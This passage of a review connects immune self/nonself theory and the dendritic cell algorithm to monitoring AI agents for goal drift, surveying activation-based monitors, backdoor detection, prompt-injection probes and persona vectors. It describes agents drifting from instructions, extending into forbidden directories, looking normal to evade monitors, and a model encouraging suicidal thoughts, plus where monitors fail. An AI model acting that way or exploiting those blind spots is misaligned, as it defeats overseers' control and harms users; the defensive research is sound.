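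In *Degenerate T-cell Recognition of Peptides on MHC Molecules Creates Large Holes*, Calis, de Boer and Keşmir (2012) estimated how many foreign peptides T cells cannot distinguish from self, by comparing human peptides with those of 174 species of bacteria and 1,000 viruses. Only 0.2% of the foreign peptides were identical to a human one, so a detector with a perfect memory of self and no cross-reactivity could in principle distinguish the other 99.8%. Once they allowed for the flexible way T cell receptors bind, about a third of the foreign peptides became indistinguishable from self. The body can tolerate these gaps because a virus usually presents many different peptides, and T cells need to recognise only some of them.

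Researchers still disagree about how much negative selection contributes. Mora and Walczak argue that testing a T cell against a small part of self provides little information about how it will react to the rest. Meyer and colleagues show that it can provide a good deal, provided that their estimates of abundance and cross-reactivity are about right. But their model also leaves many self-reactive T cells alive, and they agree that the body needs further controls, such as quorum sensing, to restrain them.

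### A reference for an AI agent

None of these studies involved AI systems, so their implications for drift detection are inferences. The two conditions for generalisation are general enough to apply to AI systems, but the numbers are not, because they depend on the chemistry of peptides.

To meet the first condition, a developer should collect the reference sample in the same setting where the agent will work. A coding agent tested only on small, tidy projects will look abnormal on its first day with a large, messy one, even if its goals have not changed. Records from deployment are the most representative, but the agent may already have drifted by then, whereas the cleanest records usually come from testing, where people have checked the agent's work. The thymus avoids this tradeoff because it makes the body's own proteins itself, so its sample is both representative and, in a healthy person,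 almost free of nonself.

The survival formula also gives the chance that a limited sample misses a type of task. If a developer records 300 randomly chosen sessions of a customer service agent, a type of task that makes up 1% of sessions has a 5% chance of being absent from the record, and one that makes up 0.1% has a 74% chance. More recordings of routine work would add little, just as a second peptide from the same cluster adds little in the thymus. The developer would do better to seek out rare but legitimate tasks and add them.

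Similarity can partly make up for missing recordings. If the monitor treats ten rare types of refund as variations on one task, a recording of any one covers all ten, and the chance that a given type is not covered falls from 74% to 5%. This helps only if all ten should be classified the same way. If one of them is a refund to an account that does not belong to the customer, the monitor learns to ignore that too.

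The measure of similarity therefore has to reflect what people care about. A command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by only one word from a command that deletes a customer database, while two correct programs that do the same thing can share hardly a line. BATMAN used laboratory measurements of binding and non-binding to learn which differences between peptides matter. A developer could similarly train a monitor on pairs of actions that people had judged equivalent or different, but this would require examples of bad behaviour, which one-class detectors don't need.

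Drift is hardest to detect when it resembles normal behaviour. An agent that suddenly starts scanning its company's network is like a page of Xhosa, and a rough detector with a modest sample should detect it. The agent in the simulated investment fund was more like HIV, because it bought an oil company with the same tool and in the same format as its earlier purchases of clean companies. A monitor that checks only the form of the trades, and generalises enough to accept an unfamiliar clean company, will accept the oil company too. A monitor that also records each company's emissions can separate the two, because they are no longer close in that representation. Mora and Walczak's argument from evolution suggests that an agent trained to avoid a monitor's alarms might learn to look normal instead of learning to keep its goal.

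Memorising self and flagging every small departure, as Tiffeau-Mayer and colleagues describe, would catch more of this drift. This works in the body because the genome fixes most of the list of self-peptides. An agent's acceptable behaviour has no such list, so the monitor would flag almost every new assignment. But some parts of an agent are fixed, including its standing instructions, permissions and tool definitions. A monitor can store exact copies of these and raise an alarm at any unauthorised change. It cannot do this for the agent's working notes, which the agent is supposed to rewrite as it works.

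## Detecting drift by modelling normal behaviour directly

A detector can model the normal examples and raise an alarm when a new observation lies too far from them, instead of trying to cover everything outside self. This approach did far better than V-detector in the 2005 comparison on network traffic, and several recent detectors for language models apply it to activations. Other well-known methods for detecting drift look similar but also learn from examples of the behaviour they are meant to catch, so they are not self/nonself detectors in the strict sense.

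### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although normal data usually vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of measurements for a new observation and μ is the average of the normal examples. Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. If the measurements are unrelated, the formula divides each difference from the average by that measurement's standard deviation and then computes the ordinary straight-line distance.

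Suppose two unrelated measurements both average 0, with variances of 4 and 1, so their standard deviations are 2 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the average, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 4/2 = 2 and the second a distance of 4/1 = 4. If both measurements follow a bell curve, about 13.5% of normal cases are farther from the average than the first point by this measure, but only about 1 in 3,000 are farther than the second. A threshold of 3 would flag only the second point, and would falsely flag about 1.1% of normal cases.

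The covariance matrix also captures relationships between measurements. An agent that reads many files usually edits many too. If the two counts have a correlation of 0.8, a session one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.05. A session one standard deviation above average on reading and one below on editing has a distance of 3.16, although neither count is unusual. The matrix relates every pair of measurements, whatever their order, whereas a rule that looks for matches in neighbouring positions depends on that order. This makes the matrix suitable for activations too.

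However, the matrix for 4,096 activations contains about 8.4 million different numbers, and with fewer than 4,097 normal examples it has no inverse. Researchers therefore simplify it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a version that measures distance only along the directions in which normal activations vary most. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ignores correlations instead. It takes the change in activations from each layer to the next and divides each number by its normal standard deviation. The paper argues that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in the directions that normally vary little. If that is right, keeping only the directions with the most variation discards the best evidence.

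### Learning from safe data alone

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the normal examples form a single cluster. An agent that does two very different jobs may produce two clusters, and an observation in the empty space between them would look normal because it lies close to the overall average.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, deal with this by dividing safe inputs into clusters. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Typically, 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, with about 100 active. Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, finds the cluster nearest to a new input and measures the distance to its centre, counting only the features most often active in safe data. Another detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, adjusts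 the autoencoder to each cluster and measures how badly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs the input's activations.

Nearby inputs share most of their active features, so each cluster occupies far fewer dimensions than the total number of features. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the number of safe examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Methods that fill the space around self with balls don't have this advantage.

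They compared their detectors with the Mahalanobis distance and with a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of activations. They trained the probe on unsafe examples as well as safe ones. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a detector scores a random unsafe input higher than a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

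| Model | Linear probe (safe and unsafe data) | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 |

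The probe performed best on every model. Clustering clearly improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance for GPT-oss 20B, but the gain was less than 0.04 for the other models. Chen and colleagues argue that a probe's advantage may not last, because new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and new kinds of harm keep appearing.

Chen and colleagues' methods came close to the best possible performance when they used 1% unsafe data to adjust the scores for particular clusters. This is possible because unsafe inputs tend to fall into a small number of the safe clusters. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes a similar approach, training probes on a few bad examples and plenty of normal data. But one of its test tasks was spam detection, which is easy for a modern language model, and the paper warns that success there does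 not guarantee success on new and complex misalignment.

These detectors screen for unsafe content. When an agent in the simulated investment fund buys an oil company, it has received no harmful request and written nothing toxic, so a high score in this table does not mean a detector would identify goal drift.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can give an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag such cases by comparing the model's internal processing with its processing of trusted examples. Drift detection requires something similar, because a drifting agent's individual actions often look normal.

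Researchers mostly test these methods on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that they train into a model and can switch on with a trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani trained language models to give a hostile reply when the prompt contained a simple or complex trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag. The complex trigger was a user biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to infer the user's job.

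Their detector does not measure distances between activations. It works as follows:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small, controlled random changes to the weights.
2. For each copy, it records how well the copy predicts the correct answers to the trusted examples, and how well it predicts the original model's own answer to the new input.
3. It calculates how closely the results for the new input rise and fall together with the results for the trusted examples. A low correlation raises an alarm.

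If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, changing the model's weights should affect both. A backdoor has to leave normal answers intact, so it tends to depend on weight changes that hardly affect them, and its outputs change separately from normal answers when the weights change.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Keenan and colleagues' method (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
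| Simple trigger, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Complex trigger, after 16,384 training examples | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worst early in training and on the complex trigger, where it was barely better than guessing. If goal drift resembles a backdoor in these respects, distance alone will miss drift that is recent or depends on the meaning of the context.

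The new method learns only from trusted examples, so it is a self/nonself detector in the strict sense. It also takes much more compute than a distance calculation, which needs just one pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that takes little compute, with a low threshold, and sending the cases it flags to one that takes more. Their method still needs a clean trusted set, but performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of that set contained the same trigger.

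Gradual drift might differ from ordinary activity less sharply than a trained backdoor does. In an experiment with an image classifier, images from an unrelated dataset also formed separate groups far from the normal ones. This helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but it suggests that an agent's first legitimate task of a new kind could trigger a false alarm.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then compares the two models on other inputs. Because the harmless text contains no triggers, the reference model does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the activations should differ most on inputs that trigger it. This could help detect drift that arises during training, where an operator has an earlier version of the model but no examples of what went wrong. The method only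 works if the drift does not appear on the harmless text. If a model has drifted in everything it does, the reference model will learn the drift too.

### Activation deltas

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) studies a narrower problem that it calls task drift, in which text from an outside source diverts a model from the user's task. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to ignore the user's question and do something else.

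Their method records the model's activations twice, each time at the last piece of text before the model answers. The first time, the model receives the user's task and a request to list everything it is about to do. The second time, the input also includes the outside text. Subtracting the first set of activations from the second gives the activation delta, which a linear probe converts into a score. Because the user's own request provides a new reference each time, an unfamiliar task is not suspicious in itself.

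The probe still needs examples of both kinds, so the researchers trained it on paragraphs with and without inserted instructions. These instructions were all harmless, such as trivia questions. The researchers then tested the probe on jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks. With activations from the best layer, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

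The probe responded to more than the presence of a question. In one test, the clean and altered paragraphs contained the same question, but only the altered ones presented it as an instruction. A probe on the first layer of a small model scored 0.618, while one on a later layer scored 0.997. The probe scored lower, at 0.934, on a private collection of about 13,000 harder cases, including long documents, other languages and tool use. A commercial classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. After retraining on that data, the probe scored 0.989.

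The deltas were about as large when the model ignored an inserted instruction as when it obeyed. An alarm therefore shows that the model recognised an instruction, which is weaker evidence of drift than a change in its behaviour. Copty and colleagues would not count an ignored instruction as drift. They also point out that the method requires access to activations, which customers of hosted models do not have.

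The method is less suited to drift that builds up without outside instructions. The agents in the investment fund appeared to drift by imitating their own earlier purchases. A developer could compare activations before and after each purchase, but a probe trained on inserted instructions has not learned to recognise that kind of change.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to track particular character traits inside a model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as flattery. From this it automatically produces a group of answers that show the trait and a group that do not. The persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

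v = (average with the trait) − (average without the trait)

A monitor scores a new answer by projecting the model's activations h onto this direction, (h · v) / |v|. A rising score during a conversation suggests that the model is moving towards the trait. To detect drift from training, a developer can ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the average scores. The developer can also correct the model by subtracting v from its activations, which suppresses the trait.

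A persona vector shows how far a model has moved and in which direction, whereas a Mahalanobis distance shows only how far. An operator who learns that a model has become more flattering knows what to investigate. But somebody has to name the trait and produce examples of it first, so a persona vector detects one known kind of nonself. A set of vectors for flattery, malice and dishonesty might miss an agent that starts to neglect its instructions to cut emissions.

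### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked more broadly how far a model has moved from its default character. They tested three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, with five prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself, minus the average across the roles it had fully adopted.

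They then tracked the models' positions on this axis through 100 conversations with simulated users on each type of subject, each lasting up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

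The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous answer. Because this drift did not simply accumulate, a monitor that looked only for slow trends could miss a sudden departure, and one that checked only occasionally could miss a temporary one.

To find out whether the movement matters, the researchers gave models different roles and followed each with a harmful request. Models farther from their default gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance from self showed only that a character was unusual, not how dangerous it was. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default, yet the demon role led to harmful answers more often.

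Lu and colleagues also used the axis to intervene. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when their position on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1. Above the threshold, the subtracted term is zero, so the activations don't change. Below it, the formula moves them back to the threshold. Applying the formula to several layers at once reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability.

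Building the axis requires examples of other characters, though not of harmful behaviour, so it is not built from self alone. Its coverage is also limited, since the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. A coding agent that gradually extends its work into forbidden directories may keep the tone and manner of a helpful assistant, in which case the axis would not detect the drift.

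### The Goal Drift Index

Most of the methods above require access to a model's activations. The Goal Drift Index, which Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) present in *SAHOO*, mainly compares answers. They designed it for a model that repeatedly revises its own work, with feedback on each answer going into the prompt for the next. The index always compares the latest answer with the first one, so slow changes cannot hide in a reference that moves with them. It adds up four signals, each with its own weight:

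| Signal | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Meaning, as the distance between numerical representations of the two answers | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent answers against the original spread | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists, code blocks and other formatting | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word or word fragment appears | 0.12 |

Sahoo and colleagues used answers that people had labelled as drifted or not drifted to fit these weights and to choose the alarm threshold, 0.44. The index therefore depends on examples of nonself, even though it measures distance from the starting point. The paper describes the calibration set as 6 tasks in one place and 18 in another, and either would be a small sample for fitting four weights and a threshold.

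The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on 63 tasks of each of three types, with up to 20 rounds of revision.

| Task type | Quality, first to last | Average Goal Drift Index | Violations of the rules for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Answering truthfully | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

The averages all stayed below the threshold, which the paper presents as evidence that its safeguards controlled drift. But there was no comparison run without the safeguards, and the paper reports no detection rate or false positive rate for the index. The truthfulness results also raise doubt, because more than half of the 170 violations were fabrications, yet the average index for these tasks was only 0.024 to 0.034 higher than for tasks with no violations. That difference is small compared with the typical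 variation of about 0.12 within each task type.

The weights also make some changes hard to detect. The wording and format signals would add only 0.33 to the index even if both changed completely. An answer whose meaning was unrelated to the original would typically score 0.5 on the semantic signal, adding 0.19. A harmful change can be much smaller than either of these, such as replacing "do not delete" with "delete". Correcting a badly wrong answer changes its content a great deal, so the index can also rise because the model has improved.

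### ATLAS

ATLAS, a system from the University of Florida and two partner institutions, is designed to prevent three kinds of failure in teams of language model agents. As *Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) defines them, an agent may depart from its task, exceed its role or rely on outdated information.

The system builds its reference from descriptions. It runs texts describing the task, the role and the current state of the work through the model and finds the main directions in the resulting activations, usually 5 to 30 for each text. It combines them in a matrix K, which gives extra weight to directions that more than one text supports. The coherence of an agent's activations h is then

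C(h) = (hᵀ K h) / |h|²

A high value means that the activations lie mostly along directions associated with the task, role and state.

To see whether drifting agents leave these directions, Pramanik and colleagues recorded 200 conversations among ten agents running on Qwen3-8B. Three other language models labelled the 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted. The average similarity to the reference was 0.81 on coherent turns and 0.43 on drifted ones. Of the failures, 87% came within two turns of the similarity falling below 0.55. A monitor could use such a fall as a warning, but the paper does not report how often the similarity fell without a failure, so the false positive rate is unknown.

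ATLAS itself raises no alarm. It adjusts the activations as the model generates each piece of text:

h ← h + αKh

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment. Sumit Jha, one of the system's developers, says in the University of Florida's *Engineering researcher seeks to prevent AI agents from going rogue* that ATLAS does nothing while an agent is doing well. The formula in the paper has no such condition. It strengthens the part of the activations that already lies along the reference directions, so the adjustment shrinks as an agent drifts away and vanishes if none of that part remains. Activation capping, by contrast, leaves normal activations alone and makes larger corrections for larger departures.

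The adjustment is also small. At the paper's settings, it strengthens any direction by at most 15%, which could raise a similarity of 0.43 to no more than 0.48 in one step. The paper reports that ATLAS raised similarity by 0.31 compared with agents that had only prompts, so most of that gain must have built up over many steps or come from other parts of the system, such as its memory management or the agent that checks the others' work.

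A team of twelve agents with ATLAS scored 54.1% on a test of memory in long group conversations, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative. Without the adjustment to activations, the team scored 52.1%, so the rest of the system accounted for more than half of the advantage. The choice of directions seems to matter, because adjusting activations along random directions reduced the score to 47.8%.

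The task and role descriptions stay fixed unless someone changes the task, but ATLAS updates its picture of the current state after every turn, using the agent's recent activations. These updates allow for legitimate change and gradually remove outdated information, but they could also introduce the agent's drift into part of the reference.

A written description can also guide a monitor that has no access to activations. Copty and colleagues tested one that checks an agent's completed actions against a profile of its purpose, tools and limits. On more than 10,000 runs of AgentDojo, a test of agents that encounter malicious instructions, the monitor's AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.843 when it had no information about the agent's purpose. If an agent's intended goal is easy to write down, a good description may be a better reference than a long record of its past behaviour.

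### Familiar and unfamiliar drift

What a method learns from largely determines which kinds of drift it can recognise.

| Method | What it learns from | Self alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, Chen and colleagues' clusters, Keenan and colleagues' method | Normal or trusted examples | Yes |
| ATLAS's coherence score | Descriptions of the task, role and state, plus recent activations | Almost: off-topic examples help to choose which layer to read |
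| Assistant Axis | The model's default answers and its answers in other roles | No, but it needs no harmful examples |
| Activation deltas | Text with and without inserted instructions | No |
| Persona vectors | Answers with and without a named trait | No |
| Goal Drift Index | Answers labelled as drifted or not drifted | No |

Methods that learn from bad examples usually do better on drift that resembles those examples, as the linear probe did on unsafe inputs. They can also generalise to new cases that share the same feature. The activation-delta probe detected jailbreaks after training only on harmless instructions because both put an instruction in a place meant for information. For other problems, a developer may have to start again. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that extending its probes to biological weapons would require new training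 data, policies and tests, and that nobody yet knows how well the probes would transfer to other deployed systems.

Methods that learn from self alone do not require anyone to predict what form drift will take. Keenan and colleagues' detector found both kinds of backdoor without prior exposure to either trigger. But these methods cannot distinguish the unfamiliar behaviour that matters from the rest. Even if a detector has a high AUROC, its alarms may still not be useful, because their usefulness also depends on how common drift is (the base rate).

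The experiments do not yet show which approach would detect unfamiliar goal drift better. The unsafe prompts, backdoors and inserted instructions in these tests differ from an agent that slowly abandons its goal under pressure. A fair comparison would train one detector on normal sessions and another on normal sessions plus some kinds of drift, then test both on a kind of drift that neither was trained on and on legitimate new assignments. A capable model may also affect the evidence a monitor receives, so results from models that do not try to may be too favourable.

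*Hodoscope* (2026) groups and ranks an agent's actions without labelled examples of misbehaviour, and leaves a human reviewer to decide whether unusual behaviour is bad. It measures success by how many actions the reviewer has to examine before finding a real problem. This approach suits unfamiliar drift better than a fixed alarm does, but only where someone has time to review the agent's actions before they cause harm.

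## Danger theory and the dendritic cell algorithm

Detectors that learn only from self flag anything unfamiliar, even if it is harmless. Immunologists had a similar problem with the theory of self and nonself, because the body tolerates a great deal of foreign material. One response was danger theory, which proposes that damage, rather than foreign material, triggers an immune response. Computer scientists later used this theory to design the dendritic cell algorithm, an anomaly detector that looks for signs that something is wrong with a computer and identifies which program was active at the time.

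### Foreign material that the body tolerates

The body usually tolerates gut bacteria and food, even though both contain proteins from other species. Many of the proteins a fetus inherits from its father are foreign to the mother, but her immune system normally does not attack the fetus.

Aickelin and Cayzer (2002), in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, list other cases that fit the theory badly. The immune system fights some tumours even though they grow from the body's own cells, and some attacks on the body's own stressed cells are useful. The body also changes with age, so T cells that tolerated it early in life might attack it later.

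Bretscher and Cohn had already added a condition to Burnet's theory in 1970. They proposed that to become active, a lymphocyte needs both a matching target and a second signal from another cell. This second signal, now called co-stimulation, makes accidental attacks on self less likely. Lafferty and Cunningham extended the idea in 1975, proposing that the signal comes from antigen-presenting cells, which pick up material in the tissues and display pieces of it to T cells. Dendritic cells, the best-known kind, pick up the body's own molecules along with foreign ones, so something else had to determine when they provide co-stimulation.

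Charles Janeway, an American immunologist, suggested in 1989 that infection triggers co-stimulation. Dendritic cells have inherited receptors for pathogen-associated molecular patterns (PAMPs), which are molecules that bacteria make and human cells do not. A dendritic cell that detects PAMPs starts to provide co-stimulation, and T cells can then respond to the material it displays. On this infectious-nonself model, the body tolerates a fetus because the fetus carries no PAMPs. The model also explains why many vaccines work poorly without an additive such as bacterial debris, a fact Janeway called "the immunologist's dirty little secret".

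It does not explain why the body tolerates gut bacteria, which also carry PAMPs. It also does not easily explain transplant rejection and autoimmune disease, which can both occur without an infection.

### Matzinger's danger model

The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994 that damage to the body's own cells triggers an immune response. Cells that die from injury or infection break open and spill their contents (necrosis), while cells that die on schedule break down in an orderly way (apoptosis). In the danger model, dendritic cells provide co-stimulation when they detect the products of necrosis or other signs of stress, and the products of apoptosis help to suppress a response. Matzinger restated the model in *Science* in 2002, arguing that the immune system responds more to things that do damage than to things that are foreign.

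Aickelin and Cayzer summarise her rules for lymphocytes. For T cells they amount to this:

- A T cell that recognises its target and receives co-stimulation becomes active. If it recognises its target without co-stimulation, it dies. Co-stimulation alone has no effect.
- Only antigen-presenting cells can provide the co-stimulation.
- An active T cell needs no further co-stimulation, but it returns to rest after a short time.

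The immune system tolerates gut bacteria under these rules as long as they stay where they do no harm. If some get into a wound, nearby dendritic cells pick them up along with other material in the damaged area, and T cells that recognise the bacteria become active.

The same thing can happen to T cells that recognise harmless self-proteins in the wound. The model therefore predicts some autoimmunity during an infection. Once the damage stops, these T cells keep meeting their targets without co-stimulation and die. Greensmith and colleagues note in their survey of artificial immune systems that the symptoms of multiple sclerosis often appear with an infection, which fits this account.

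### Objections and replies

Critics have asked what a danger signal is. Matzinger admitted that this was unclear, and thought it might be either the release of a molecule or the loss of some normal contact between cells. Without a definition, anyone can explain an immune response by supposing there was danger, and the lack of one by supposing there wasn't. Immunologists have since identified many candidates, including DNA, uric acid and the energy-carrying molecule ATP when they are found outside cells. These candidates make the model easier to test, but having so many still makes it hard to refute.

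Transplant surgery is another difficulty for the danger model. The operation damages tissue whoever the donor is, but patients readily reject a stranger's kidney and generally accept one from an identical twin. A defender of the model can answer that the damage provides co-stimulation in both cases, while only the stranger's kidney gives T cells much to recognise. This is a good answer, but foreignness is still an important part of the explanation.

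Matzinger also kept negative selection. In her model, immature T cells cannot receive co-stimulation, so those that recognise anything in the thymus die. She needed this step because a dendritic cell's own molecules are always present when it provides co-stimulation. T cells that recognised those molecules would otherwise become active and destroy the dendritic cells.

Greensmith and colleagues wrote in 2010 that immunologists had been slow to accept danger theory, partly because it lacked experimental evidence. Researchers now recognise that one broad family of receptors can respond to both microbial patterns and products of damage, so Janeway's and Matzinger's mechanisms can work side by side. Danger theory has held up better as an explanation of when T cells become active than as a replacement for the self/nonself distinction.

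### The move into computing

Aickelin and Cayzer wrote the first paper devoted to using danger theory in artificial immune systems. They did not defend the theory as biology and said that its truth mattered little for building better systems. They hoped a system based on it would improve on negative selection in three ways: it would only have to consider nonself that appeared near a danger signal, it would not need to screen its detectors against all of self, and it could cope when self changed.

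If a company installs a new accounting program, a negative selection system may raise alarms at everything the program does. A system based on danger theory would ignore the program unless the computer also showed signs of trouble, such as a burst of failed connections. But it can't respond until some damage, or at least an early sign of it, has occurred.

Aickelin and Cayzer anticipated the objection that "danger" was just a new word for "nonself". They argued that a danger signal has a meaning in the world, whereas nonself is usually just a set of measurements that differ from the recorded ones. But they conceded that somebody has to define a suitable danger signal, and that the system could succeed or fail depending on that choice. They also left open what "near" should mean. In the body, danger spreads through the surrounding tissue, but a computer might use closeness in time instead.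 They warned that a system's response should not set off further danger signals, as could happen if it shut down a program that others depended on.

A 2003 paper by Aickelin and others proposed an intrusion detector of this kind. According to *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Aickelin, Greensmith and Twycross, 2013), the detector would collect signals from computers and the network and match them with alerts from existing security tools. The 2003 team expected this to avoid the scaling problems of negative selection and produce few false alarms, but they had not yet specified the algorithm and did not know where the signals would come from.

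### How the dendritic cell algorithm works

The dendritic cell algorithm came from a British research programme called the Danger Project. *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer, 2005) presented a prototype modelled on dendritic cells, which begin in an immature state and collect material and signals from the surrounding tissue. Signs of damage or infection turn them into mature cells, which activate T cells. Signs of orderly cell death turn them into semi-mature cells, which make T cells tolerate the collected material.

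The algorithm takes in two streams of data. The first contains signals, which measure the computer's condition. The second contains suspects, which the papers call antigens, such as the identification numbers of running programs. The algorithm uses each number only as a label, and never examines the program itself or compares it with a record of self.

*The DCA* (Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2010) describes a version of the algorithm that detects port scans, in which a program contacts many computers to find out which services they run. Intruders often do this before an attack. An expert assigns each measurement to a category and scales it to between 0 and 100. Fixed weights for each category determine how much its measurements add to three running totals.

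| Signal | Meaning in the body | Example in the port-scan detector | Weight for migration | Weight for mature | Weight for semi-mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMP | Microbes are present | "Destination unreachable" errors per second | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Danger | Cells are dying from damage | Network packets sent per second | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe | Cells are dying on schedule | Steadiness of the packet rate | 6 | −12 | 1 |

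A further signal, inflammation, doubles the effect of the others. In this detector, it switches on when someone logs in remotely as the administrator.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It updates the signals once a second. Whenever a monitored program makes a system call, it puts a copy of the program's number in a shared store.
2. Each of 100 artificial cells takes some copies from the store and reads all the current signals.
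3. The cell multiplies the signals by their weights and adds the results to its three running totals.
4. When the migration total passes the cell's own threshold, the cell stops sampling. The thresholds are random numbers between 30 and 90, so different cells cover different lengths of time. Strong signals make all of them stop sooner.
5. If the cell's mature total is higher than its semi-mature total, it becomes mature, and the algorithm marks every copy the cell holds as anomalous. Otherwise the cell becomes semi-mature, and the algorithm marks the copies as normal. The cell then starts again from zero.
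6. At the end, each suspect gets a score equal to its anomalous copies divided by all its copies. This is the mature context antigen value, or MCAV.

A harmless program running during an attack will end up in some mature cells. The algorithm relies on repetition to clear it, since a program that also runs when nothing is wrong receives normal verdicts too. This does not work for a harmless program that runs only during the attack.

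### The deterministic version

The original algorithm was hard to analyse. *Artificial Dendritic Cells* (2009) puts the number of adjustable parameters at more than 15 and admits that, with so much randomness, it was not clear which part was detecting the anomalies. Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, removed the random elements and reduced the signals to two, danger (D) and safe (S). At each time step the algorithm calculates

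csm = S + D

k = D − 2S

The variable csm, short for co-stimulation, measures how much signal has arrived, and k measures whether that signal indicates an anomaly. The algorithm subtracts csm from each cell's lifespan and adds k to the cell's running total. When the lifespan reaches zero or less, the cell returns "anomalous" if the total is positive and "normal" if it is negative. The algorithm distributes copies of the items being checked to the cells in turn.

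In a small example, two cells have lifespans of 50 and 100, and the two suspects are a web browser and a scanning program. The browser is active in steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the scanner in steps 3 and 4. Each active suspect makes two system calls per step, so each cell gets one copy from each active suspect.

| Step | D | S | csm | k | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 | −50 | Browser |
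| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 | Browser |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | Browser, scanner |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 50 | Scanner |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | −60 | Browser |

The short-lived cell has 10 units of lifespan left after step 1 and runs out in step 2, with a total of −70. It restarts and then runs out in every later step, because each csm is above 50. The long-lived cell runs out in steps 3 and 5.

| Cell | Steps covered | Total k | Verdict | Browser copies | Scanner copies |
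|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 1–2 | −70 | Normal | 2 | 0 |
| Short-lived | 3 | 80 | Anomalous | 1 | 1 |
| Short-lived | 4 | 50 | Anomalous | 0 | 1 |
| Short-lived | 5 | −60 | Normal | 1 | 0 |
| Long-lived | 1–3 | 10 | Anomalous | 3 | 1 |
| Long-lived | 4–5 | −10 | Normal | 1 | 1 |

Three of the scanner's four copies carry an anomalous verdict, so its MCAV is 0.75. The browser's is 4/8, or 0.5, which is high for a harmless program. Three of its four anomalous copies come from the long-lived cell's first verdict, which was barely positive. The MCAV gives that verdict as much weight as the short-lived cell's total of 80.

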